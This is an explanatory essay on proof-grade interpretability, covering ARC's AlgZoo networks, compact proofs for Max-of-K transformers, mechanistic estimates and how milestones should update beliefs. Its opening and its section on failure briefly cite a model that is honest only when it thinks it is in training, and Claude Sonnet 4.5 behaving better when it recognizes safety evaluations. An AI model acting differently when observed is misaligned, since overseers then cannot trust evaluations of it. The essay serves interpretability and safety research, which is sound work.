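# Intermediate Results That Would Change the Case for Proof-Grade Interpretability

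## What proof-grade interpretability means

Proof-grade interpretability is a research aim in AI safety. Its proponents want to explain a neural network's internal computation precisely enough to prove something about its behavior on untested inputs, or to estimate that behavior numerically with comparable rigor. This is a stricter standard than that of most other work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks into the algorithms they carry out. Results so far concern toy networks. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Frontier language models are larger by many orders of magnitude.

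The motive for proof-grade interpretability is that testing shows how a model behaves only on the inputs tested, while a safety argument must also cover inputs that will arrive later. Testing can miss a failure because it is rare. If a model fails on one input in a million, a hundred thousand random tests will miss the failure about nine times in ten. Testing can also miss failures when the tested inputs differ systematically from the ones that matter. *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post by the center's executive director, mentions a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. More tests of the same kind would never expose such a model, but an explanation of why its answers are accurate might.

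### Networks, inputs and claims about them

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, are set during training. An input passes through a series of layers that multiply, add and apply simple non-linear functions. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed from run to run. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

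An accuracy figure such as "99%" means little without an input distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. For toy networks, researchers can specify this distribution exactly, for instance as pairs of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve. Developers of a commercial chatbot know the distribution of users' messages only through examples, so proofs and estimates for its model would lack the exact distribution available for toy networks.

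### One small network at four levels of rigor

The smallest network that ARC analyzes in *AlgZoo* has ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and outputs the position of the smaller. It gets roughly one pair in 13,000 wrong.

ARC also built an idealized version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. It takes two inputs, x and y, and has two hidden units, each of which replaces any negative result with zero. After the network reads x, one unit holds max(x, 0) and the other max(−x, 0). The weights then combine y with these stored values, so that the units hold max(y − x, 0) and max(x − y, 0). The output layer subtracts one from the other to score the two positions, giving y − x for the first and x − y for the second. With inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. The trained network, once rescaled,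 has the same pattern of signs, but its magnitudes are less tidy.

The description above is an illustrative circuit if it is offered as an account of the trained network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverer claims carries out a particular behavior. An illustrative circuit gives the reader a hypothesis about the mechanism but no error rate, because it leaves out the irregularities that cause the errors.

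A causally tested circuit adds interventions. In the idealized network, forcing the first hidden unit to zero after the second number arrives should make both scores zero whenever y is larger than x and leave the results for other pairs unchanged. If the trained network responds in nearly the same way, the experimenter can conclude that the unit plays its hypothesized role on the inputs tested and, by statistical inference, on most others from the same distribution. The test doesn't establish what the unit does on unusual inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this weakness in the usual automated methods for finding circuits, which rely on heuristics or approximations and give no guarantee over a continuous range of inputs. Its algorithms use neural-network verifiers to prove, for vision models, that a circuit agrees with the full model across a whole region of inputs.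 The proof covers only agreement within that region, and the model itself may still be wrong there.

A mechanistic estimate also produces a number. ARC observed that the difference between the trained network's two scores takes the form ax − by, where a and b depend on which of six wedges of the plane the input pair falls in. In four wedges, comparing the coefficients shows that the network makes no mistakes. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true line x = y, and errors occur only in the slivers between the two lines. A relative mismatch of δ tilts the line by about δ/2 radians. There is one sliver at each end, so together they fill about δ of the 2π radians in a full circle. Because the bell-curve distribution is the same in every direction, the error rate is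 about δ/2π, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. ARC ran no inputs to get the estimate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match it.

Such an estimate is a best guess, as trustworthy as the method's record on cases where someone has checked the true answer. The guess is almost exact for this network, but for larger networks it will rest on assumptions about the parts nobody has analyzed.

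A proof gives an upper bound on the error rate instead of an estimate. If exact arithmetic on the weights shows that the larger coefficient exceeds the smaller by a fraction of at most δ in both problem wedges, and that the other four wedges contain no errors, then the error rate cannot exceed δ/2π. This holds for every network whose weights pass the check, regardless of how those weights were found. But the bound only limits the average. A model proven right 99.99% of the time could still fail disastrously in the remaining 0.01%, so ruling out disasters requires a proof specifically about them.

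With ten weights, the estimate and the proof are nearly the same calculation, but they differ more as networks get deeper. ARC points out that the number of regions to check grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one soon takes more computation than sampling.

### Bounds and compact proofs

A bound is a number that a quantity provably cannot cross. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the general form for a network's performance. Let D be the input distribution, with a correct label l for each input t; let M be the model and f a function that scores its output. The theorem to prove is

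E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

The left side is the model's true average score, and b is the lower bound. The closer b is to the true score, the tighter the bound. One can prove that any model is at least 0% accurate without looking at its weights. This bound is vacuous, as is any bound no better than chance, because it would also hold for a useless network.

At the other extreme, a brute-force proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers. The proof is valid, and its bound equals the model's true accuracy. But it teaches us nothing about how the model works, because the same procedure would work on any network, or even on a table of memorized answers. Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, described the trade-off between computation and proved accuracy in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Someone who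 checks only half the inputs, and finds the model right on all of them, has proved that it is at least 50% accurate. Without understanding the model, proving each additional percentage point takes the same amount of additional computation.

Checking every possible input soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross and his colleagues worked with a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that reads a few numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. Four numbers allow 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, and Gross says running them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Gross compares the computation for twenty numbers to training GPT-4, and a language model has a far larger vocabulary and reads far longer inputs.

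A compact proof reaches a useful bound with much less computation than brute force. Its author sorts the inputs into groups and bounds how badly the model can do on each group, without running the model on every input. Choosing groups that behave alike takes knowledge of the mechanism, which is why a short proof with a tight bound is evidence of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that come from elsewhere. A verifier program takes in the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. "Compact" refers to the computation needed to check the proof. Gross leaves out the time spent finding the proof, which may be enormous, but that time also affects whether the approach is practical.

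### Why ARC turned from proofs to estimates

ARC supported and welcomed the compact-proof work. But in a post accompanying the paper, it called provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal and gave two connected reasons.

One is the way errors add up. An explanation of a trained network leaves some weights unexplained that look like noise, and the approximation error from ignoring them is called structureless error. Suppose these weights make 10,000 small contributions to the error, each of size 0.01 and of either sign. If the signs are unrelated, the contributions mostly cancel and their sum is typically around 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless its author can rule that case out, and the gap between the worst case and the typical case widens as networks grow. Gross and colleagues found that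 their bounds loosened in this way as they shortened their proofs.

The other reason is that ruling out an alignment means proving an absence of structure, which mathematicians find extremely hard even in simple settings. Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, although everyone expects it. ARC proposes to reason about networks the way people reason about π, by assuming there is no structure, making the best guess on that assumption, and revising it when someone points out structure. ARC first called the result a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument and now prefers "mechanistic estimate". The method gives up certainty for accuracy. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applied it to the same kind of largest-number model, approximating the error terms that the proofs had bounded. By ARC's account, its estimates came much closer to the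 true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

A mechanistic estimate also differs from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that takes n-bit inputs and outputs a number. A simple analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but someone then runs a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling puts the average at 1, assuming the hundred inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, because it counts the hundred known cases and keeps the default of 0 for the rest until it is given a structural reason to change. Sampling looks far more sensible here, but ARC replies that if the network does output 1 everywhere, a short explanation of that fact exists and someone should supply it. ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures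 that, with suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Humans need not be able to read this advice, which ARC expects to be written in a formal language and possibly to be as large and opaque as the network itself.

The weaker standard also has drawbacks. A researcher at ARC concedes that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and that an estimate built on heuristic assumptions can perform terribly when an assumption is false. ARC responds that some further argument would then explain the failure and correct the estimate. That does little to help a developer who has to decide before anyone has found the argument.

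Gross is more hopeful about proofs. He told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling them up. He described projects that would fine-tune networks to suppress the noise, and ways of arranging the remaining components systematically so that their overlaps take little computation to bound. These remedies change the network, which leaves open whether it would still perform as well as the original. ARC's pessimism looks better founded on the evidence of the toy proofs, though it is a judgment about difficulty that no theorem supports.

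Some results therefore bear on strict proof and others on mechanistic estimates, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. An estimator that beats sampling on a thousand networks could still fail on the next one. A vacuous bound on a large network would not count against ARC's program, since ARC predicts vacuous bounds.

*Returning to ARC* puts the chance that the center reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, so intermediate results have to justify the work. The main candidates are a useful proof about a model trained on natural data, a complete explanation of a very small network or of one capability of a small language model, and estimators that outperform sampling, especially on rare outputs. Plotting the resources needed for an explanation against model size would show whether any of these successes can extend to larger models, and theorems might settle parts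 of the question in principle.

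## Choosing results that should change an estimate

A result is evidence that proof-grade interpretability will eventually work if the result is more likely when the research program will succeed than when it will fail. This doesn't depend on how impressive the result looks. For example, a careful diagram of a small network's circuit may take a year of skilled labor, but if researchers could draw such diagrams whether or not their methods extend to large models, another one should barely change an estimate.

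"Will work" needs a definition too, because the program has several steps and a milestone usually tests only one. ARC hopes to monitor a powerful model's training to detect structure as it forms, then turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs to estimate some quantity relevant to safety. A contest between estimators on small networks tests the middle of this plan. One can expect ARC to do well in such contests and still doubt that anyone will extract the advice from a frontier model.

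### How far one result moves an estimate

For example, an observer might give the program a 10% chance of working, and expect researchers to reach a certain milestone with probability 60% if it will work and 10% if it won't. Out of 1,000 such programs, 100 would work, and 60 of those would reach the milestone. Of the 900 that wouldn't work, 90 would also reach it. So 60 of the 150 programs that reach the milestone would work, and reaching it raises the estimate to 40%. Of the 850 that miss it, 40 would work, so missing it lowers the estimate to about 5%.

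The calculation is quicker in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Success is six times as likely if the program will work as it is if the program won't, so it multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 9, or 40%. Failure multiplies the original odds by 40/90.

Suppose researchers then reach a second milestone that would also multiply the odds by six on its own. Multiplying again gives 36 to 9, or 80%. This is correct only if the two successes are independent both when the program will work and when it won't. Milestones that share a cause don't meet this condition. For example, ARC and the platform AIcrowd run a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve ARC's estimates for networks with random weights. When such networks are wide, their activations have a nearly bell-shaped distribution. A method that exploits this could estimate both average and rare outputs well but fail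 on trained networks, whose weights contain learned structure.

Suppose that, after the first success, the second has a probability of 90% if the program will work and 80% if it won't. The second success then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, raising the estimate from 40% to 43%. Failures can also provide overlapping evidence, for instance when one understaffed team misses two deadlines. Two milestones are closer to independent evidence when different teams reach them with different methods on different kinds of network.

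### What to fix before the test

Anyone who wants a result to count should settle seven choices before seeing it, because settling any of them afterward leaves room to make a failure look like a success.

| Choice | A commitment made in advance | How to bend it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | One named network, with its exact weights | Train several networks and report the one that turned out easy |
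| Quantity | Accuracy on a stated input distribution | Switch to another quantity, or to a narrower range of inputs |
| Baseline | The best sampling method available | Compare with a crude version of sampling |
| Compute budget | A total that includes the search for the explanation | Count only the final calculation |
| Pass threshold | An average error no larger than the baseline's | Call a near miss "competitive" |
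| Deadline | A calendar date | Ask for another six months, repeatedly |
| Test cases | An outsider picks them once the method is final | Tune the method on the cases and drop the awkward ones |

Relaxing any of these requirements makes a pass more likely even if the program won't work. If that probability rises from 10% to 30% in the example above, a pass raises the estimate to only 18%.

ARC's standing challenge on a 432-parameter AlgZoo network specifies the model, the quantity to estimate, the baseline and the measure of error, but sets no deadline. Because an estimate for one network can be accurate by luck, ARC proposes averaging a method's squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks trained from different random starting points, which takes more compute.

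One reader has already claimed success on this network, in a comment under *Returning to ARC*. The reader's supporting summary, written by an AI model, gives an accuracy of 0.953019 computed from the weights and a sampled accuracy that matches it to all six decimals. Sampling would need more than a hundred billion runs to be that precise, so the figures more likely match because they came from the same set of inputs. The code is private, and the summary omits the comparison that the challenge requires between the method's computation and that of sampling.

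The compute budget matters especially for ARC, because its matching sampling principle takes the advice about a network's structure as given. An estimator could beat sampling once it has the advice, but finding that advice could take more compute than training the network. The estimator would still pass if the budget left out the search for advice.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to extract it. This is a good way to keep people from choosing the test for their own method. But a blind test can still contain a shortcut that real cases would lack. In this one, the colleagues had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search.

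Fixing a target in advance can also harm the research. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. One of his projects went a month or two without a clear goal before producing anything interesting. This is a reason not to plan daily work around milestones, but funders and other outsiders still need them to judge the program.

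### What Christiano has staked

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives several numbers for its prospects, and they refer to different things. The "~10% chance" already mentioned is for reaching all of ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' labor obsolete. According to a footnote, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend its methods to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to make estimates of the quality it is aiming for, including answers to questions that are intractable for sampling.

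Christiano puts the odds at "less than 50-50" that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it in the first place, a hypothesis that ARC's plan depends on. For neural networks, "finding" means training. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network through many small adjustments, can also find explanations. The two figures don't conflict, because ARC could run out of time even if the hypothesis is true. He considers ARC's other main premise, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, very likely. A result showing only that some network has an explanation should therefore change his estimate very little, whereas one showing that finding the explanation was not much harder than training the network should change it a lot.

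If ARC fails, he sees "a significant probability that we'll figure it out within the next 6-12 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. He did not put a figure on "significant". As a rough illustration, if the probability were 50% and a program that will succeed would never be judged a failure, a year without a verdict of failure should raise a 10% estimate of success to about 18%.

Christiano didn't specify what ARC would have to observe to reach that verdict. He came closest in a reply to a comment, where he wrote that if a method doesn't scale as well as the training process, ARC is "prepared to give up on it". This commitment is testable, since researchers can measure how both scale across several model sizes. But it applies only to individual methods, so ARC could abandon one after another without abandoning the program.

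On the positive side, he said explaining the AlgZoo models could be a "huge milestone for us". He also said a successful explanation of a chess-playing network should let its user predict how often the network wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. The predicted win rate should drop in games where the network isn't trying to win. Christiano expects this to be about as hard as explaining a language model, so it would test a research program that was nearly finished.

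Even if the estimate fell a lot, the work might still be worth doing. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks few other projects compare. Someone who halved his 10% estimate would have to compare the work with other projects again.

### What pragmatists and ambitious researchers would count

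In late 2025, interpretability researchers argued in public about which results show progress. The Google DeepMind interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and announced a "pragmatic" approach. It now measures its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress on the larger problem. It would judge ambitious reverse-engineering the same way, by its "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

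The team reached this position through its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people may be able to interpret. For much of 2024 it tracked how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. The team learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on these features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data. They mostly didn't, and the team later gave this research a lower priority. In the terms of the worked example, the reconstruction scores could have improved whether or not the tool was useful, while better classifiers were much more likely if it was.

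The team also holds work on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because it is too easy to study quirks that won't generalize. So a tighter proven bound on a toy network would do little to persuade them. They "can't rule out" that the ambitious goals would work with time and investment, and they would welcome a complex method that verifiably works on an important task. Nanda is more doubtful about guarantees. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he didn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

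Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after the DeepMind post. He would measure progress by the quality of explanations. One test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations in ways that shouldn't matter if a proposed circuit is correct, then makes the same check. Gao also counts simpler circuits as progress, and he thinks the field could reach an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

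Gao reports that the strongest metrics available give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A zero is therefore very weak evidence against a technique, since a promising young one would probably score zero too. The first score above zero would be much stronger evidence in favor of the technique that got it. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he names no result that would make him give up.

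The DeepMind team hasn't set a score or a date that would bring it back to the ambitious goal either. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda said that none of the work he knew to be in progress seemed likely to change his mind about sparse autoencoders, though he would love to have it changed. A commenter under Gao's post described evidence that had made them more sceptical. They had once hoped that heuristic arguments would make human explanations far more robust, but lost confidence partly because of self-repair, the tendency of some components to compensate when an experimenter disables others.

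ARC shares some views with each camp. It regards full understanding of AlgZoo's models as practically a prerequisite for understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. But it also concentrates on applications such as estimating the probability of rare outputs, where it says partial success could be useful in practice. Its view of tiny models is compatible with DeepMind's caution about them. If explaining a tiny network is a prerequisite, permanent failure would be very bad news, but success might still depend on quirks of small networks, so it would justify only a modest update.

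In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that most neurons in language models have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, is close to 90%. An OpenAI employee thought people might remember this as a major moment in the history of science. Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, and objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes an observer who had seen interpretability researchers, including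 Gao, describe the work as merely "fine", and adds that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Agreeing beforehand on a model and a definition of "readable" would have removed part of this dispute. The result should count for little so far in the case for proof-grade interpretability, because a label on a neuron neither bounds nor estimates the network's behavior. Nanda raised the related problem that a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could play a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron.

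### Why failure is harder to read

When researchers miss a milestone, they may have put in too little effort, used a poor method, or attempted something impossible. Outsiders who see only that the date passed without a result can't tell which of these happened.

Too little effort could explain a failure here. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers on this approach at between one and ten. Suppose that so small a group has only a fifth of the chances in the worked example, or a 12% chance of reaching the milestone if the program will work and 2% if it won't. Success is still six times as likely if the program will work, so it still raises the estimate from 10% to 40%. Failure now lowers the estimate only to 9%, instead of 5%. A failure should therefore count for less when less effort went into the test,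 though a success should count just as much.

A poor method is easier to identify when another method passes the same test. Anthropic's researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing safety evaluations, because it behaved better when it recognized them. Their best tool was a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's activations, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work by many groups. The Google DeepMind team could learn from that failure because the task was clearly possible and lack of effort was an unlikely explanation. Proof-grade interpretability rarely offers such a comparison, because no rival method produces proofs or mechanistic estimates for large networks. Public contests help a little by bringing in people with other ideas.

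Impossibility is the hardest of the three to establish, since no number of failed attempts proves it. ARC's matching sampling principle makes this even harder, because a bad estimate may only mean that nobody has found the right advice yet.

Changes to the program can also make an earlier failure hard to interpret. David Matolcsi raised a series of objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of them than it had in 2025. ARC also acknowledges that much of what it now considers central appeared after Matolcsi's critique. Changing a plan in response to criticism is sensible, but a failure of the 2025 plan may then count for little against the 2026 one. Bolder claims should make the new plan easier to test, if ARC states before each test how much effort it will spend and which claim it would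 give up if the test failed.

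## Turning a mechanism into a proof: the toy-model results

A compact proof leaves little room to argue about whether a test was passed, because the bound either holds or doesn't, and anyone can count the arithmetic needed to check it. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding a network's mechanism makes possible a proof that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. They chose the simplest setting they could because formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software.

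The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 17 million possible ones. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 17 million. The researchers then trained another 604 networks to do the same with five, ten or twenty numbers. The task is called "Max-of-K", where K is the length of the sequence.

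### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one layer, containing only one attention head. The head gives each number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at each position. A direct path also runs from the last number in the sequence to the output, bypassing the head. The output is 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction.

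The team worked out the mechanism from one network, then checked its main features in all 151. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number increases by one. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence 50, 47, 20, 8, the 50 gets about 41 times the weight of the 47.

The head then copies whatever it has attended to. On average, copying a number raises its output score about 22 points above the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path also matters little, with typical entries of about 2.5 points.

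The margin is smallest when other numbers in the sequence are close to the largest. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so copying puts it ahead of 49 by roughly 1.5 points. An unlucky pair of entries in the direct path could reverse that. A proof that assumes the worst about small effects will fail on sequences like this one first.

### From brute force to cheaper proofs

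Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy for any weights, so the team could reuse the argument for all of its networks. The argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and the team left that gap for later work.

Brute force uses no knowledge of the weights. For four numbers it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For twenty it would take about 2¹⁴⁸, which the paper estimates is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Gross's comparison in the interview with training GPT-4 therefore greatly understated the compute brute force would need.

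The first large saving takes surprisingly little insight. Gross told Filan that one only needs to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, and can treat everything else as error. The saving comes from the averaging in the attention head. Take the sequence 50, 20, 35, 10 and one wrong answer, such as 35. Multiplying that answer's lead over 50 by a suitable positive number doesn't change its sign, and turns the lead into a plain sum:

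lead = F + f(20) + f(35)

Here F is the combined contribution of the 50 and the final 10, and f(t) is the contribution of a number t in one of the remaining positions. The simpler sequences 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 35, 35, 10 have leads of F + 2f(20) and F + 2f(35). If both are negative, so is their average, which equals the lead in the original sequence. So if the network rejects the wrong answer in both simpler sequences, it also rejects it in the original. This sketch ignores position, which the full proof handles by assuming the least favorable order.

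The proof now only has to check sequences made of a maximum, a final number and one repeated third number. The number of such sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the count of numbers the network can read) and no longer grows exponentially with sequence length. For sequences of four numbers, this cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. For sequences of twenty numbers, it guarantees 88.4% and runs in under two minutes.

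A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000, whose cube is more than a hundred trillion, so the team also looked for proofs whose computation grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. These proofs need to use how the head picks out the maximum. Because attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, a proof can group all numbers that are at least a chosen gap below the maximum and check only the worst case among them. It counts any sequence with a smaller number inside that gap as an error. If the gap were six throughout, for example, the proof would count every sequence with a number one to five below the maximum as an error, and could guarantee at most 72% accuracy. The real proofs allow different gaps for different cases. The basic sub-cubic version guarantees 70.2%.

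Half of that figure depends on how the proof groups its terms. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of y + (10 − y), where y lies between 0 and 10. The answer is 10. But a proof that minimizes the two terms separately to save time sets y to 0 in one and to 10 in the other, and gets 0. The team avoids this by moving the part of one term that varies with y into the other before minimizing. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

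The team also looked for ways to reduce the computation involving the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern in this table, the steady rise with size, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can keep only this pattern (a rank-one approximation) and bound the error from dropping the rest. In the table below, v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the network, 32.

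| Proof | Fact about the weights | Growth in cost | Operations (K = 4) | Guarantee (K = 4) | Guarantee (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | Not feasible |
| Cubic | The head attends to one number | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention rises with size, whatever the last number | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| Low-rank attention | One pattern dominates the attention scores | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 54.7% |
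| Quadratic attention | The same pattern, with the error bounded matrix by matrix | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Even the 31.6% bound is not vacuous, since a network that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time. Some other variants give vacuous bounds, and the worst guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 17 million sequences.

The v²d term always remains because the team found no way to bound the copying step with little computation. They attribute this partly to not understanding how a network with a width of only 32 can copy 64 different numbers.

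These results support a narrower conclusion than the 95% figure suggests. *Evaluating Explanations* holds that non-vacuous bounds generally require a causal, mechanistic explanation. But the cubic proof requires very little mechanistic explanation, and it achieves by far the best combination of compute and accuracy. The proofs that use the mechanism in detail need about a sixteenth of the compute but lose 25 percentage points or more of accuracy. On networks this small, the most elaborate of them save no further compute. They reduce the compute needed to check the attention scores, but because of the copying step, their total compute still grows as fast as that of the basic sub-cubic proof.

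### Does understanding make proofs shorter and bounds tighter?

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They then looked for a correlation between understanding and proof length, and another between the accuracy of an explanation and the tightness of the bound.

They measured understanding by counting what they call a proof's unexplained dimensions, the free quantities it must still fill in by checking cases. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ of them, one for each of the 64 outputs on each sequence. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Across the whole set, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions are shorter.

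This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The number of unexplained dimensions and the number of operations both depend on how many cases a proof has to check, so they would tend to fall together anyway. The correlation also comes mostly from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the paper's main table, those with fewer unexplained dimensions don't reliably use fewer operations.

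The correlation between accurate explanations and tight bounds is more informative, because it compares different networks under the same type of proof. The rank-one approximation describes some networks better than others, depending on how far the strongest attention pattern outweighs the next. Bounds were tighter for the networks it described better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio between the two patterns was associated with a bound about two percentage points closer to the true accuracy. Differences in this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks at K = 4, and 22% to 42% in the other sets. So the tightness of the bound depends partly on the quality of the explanation, but other differences between the networks matter at least as much.

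Pooling all the strategies reverses the result, so that more understanding goes with worse bounds. The paper identifies this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A more detailed explanation allows a shorter proof, and a shorter proof usually discards more information. We therefore can't judge an explanation well from a 60% bound without comparing it with the bounds from other proofs of about the same length.

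### How small errors compound

The low-rank proofs lose accuracy mainly because of structureless error. A small example shows how fast this error can grow when a network multiplies several matrices. If a list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, is multiplied by a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all +0.01 or −0.01, with no pattern in the signs, each result is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. That sum is typically around 0.1 but would be 1 in the worst case.

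Multiplying the result by a second matrix of the same kind reduces the typical size to about 0.01, and after four matrices it is about 0.0001. The worst case stays at 1, so each matrix makes the bound ten times looser relative to the real error.

Something similar happens in the Max-of-K network, where the attention table is the product of four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied together what remained. The entries in any one row of the resulting table differ by less than 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one adds about 7, so this error is too small to make the head attend more to 49 than to 50. A standard bound on the product allows for a difference of 10.7. Bounding the four matrices separately, without multiplying them, allows for about 43, enough to reverse the order of two numbers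 six apart.

The leftover part does nothing by the usual interpretability tests. Gross told Filan he thought removing it from the attention scores improved the network's performance. A proof must still account for it, because it isn't exactly zero.

Multiplying the matrices would remove most of the problem here, and Gross doesn't think that step alone takes too much computation, even in a large network. But when a non-linear operation sits between the matrices, the prover has to consider every way the non-linear parts might respond, and the work approaches that of running the network on all its inputs. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability alone won't tighten the bounds. One remedy they suggest is to accept typical-case estimates, as ARC did.

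### Proofs about non-linear layers

The Max-of-K network lacks a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that each apply a non-linear function. Gross considers these non-linear parts the hardest to compress. Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tackled an MLP in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks use ReLU neurons, a common type that replaces negative values with zero.

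Other researchers had already explained networks that do this task, but the demands of a proof exposed a gap in their explanations. Nanda and colleagues found a readable algorithm in 2023 but did not explain how the MLP computes the output scores the algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP of a related network and described the results. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that such a description is no smaller than the thing it describes, and that no one could produce one for a much larger set of inputs.

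The new account treats the MLP as a method of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow boxes. Each neuron supplies one box. In a simplified version, the network places its two inputs on a circle at angles α and β. A neuron tuned to angle θ receives

cos(α − θ) + cos(β − θ) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · cos(s − θ), where s = (α + β)/2.

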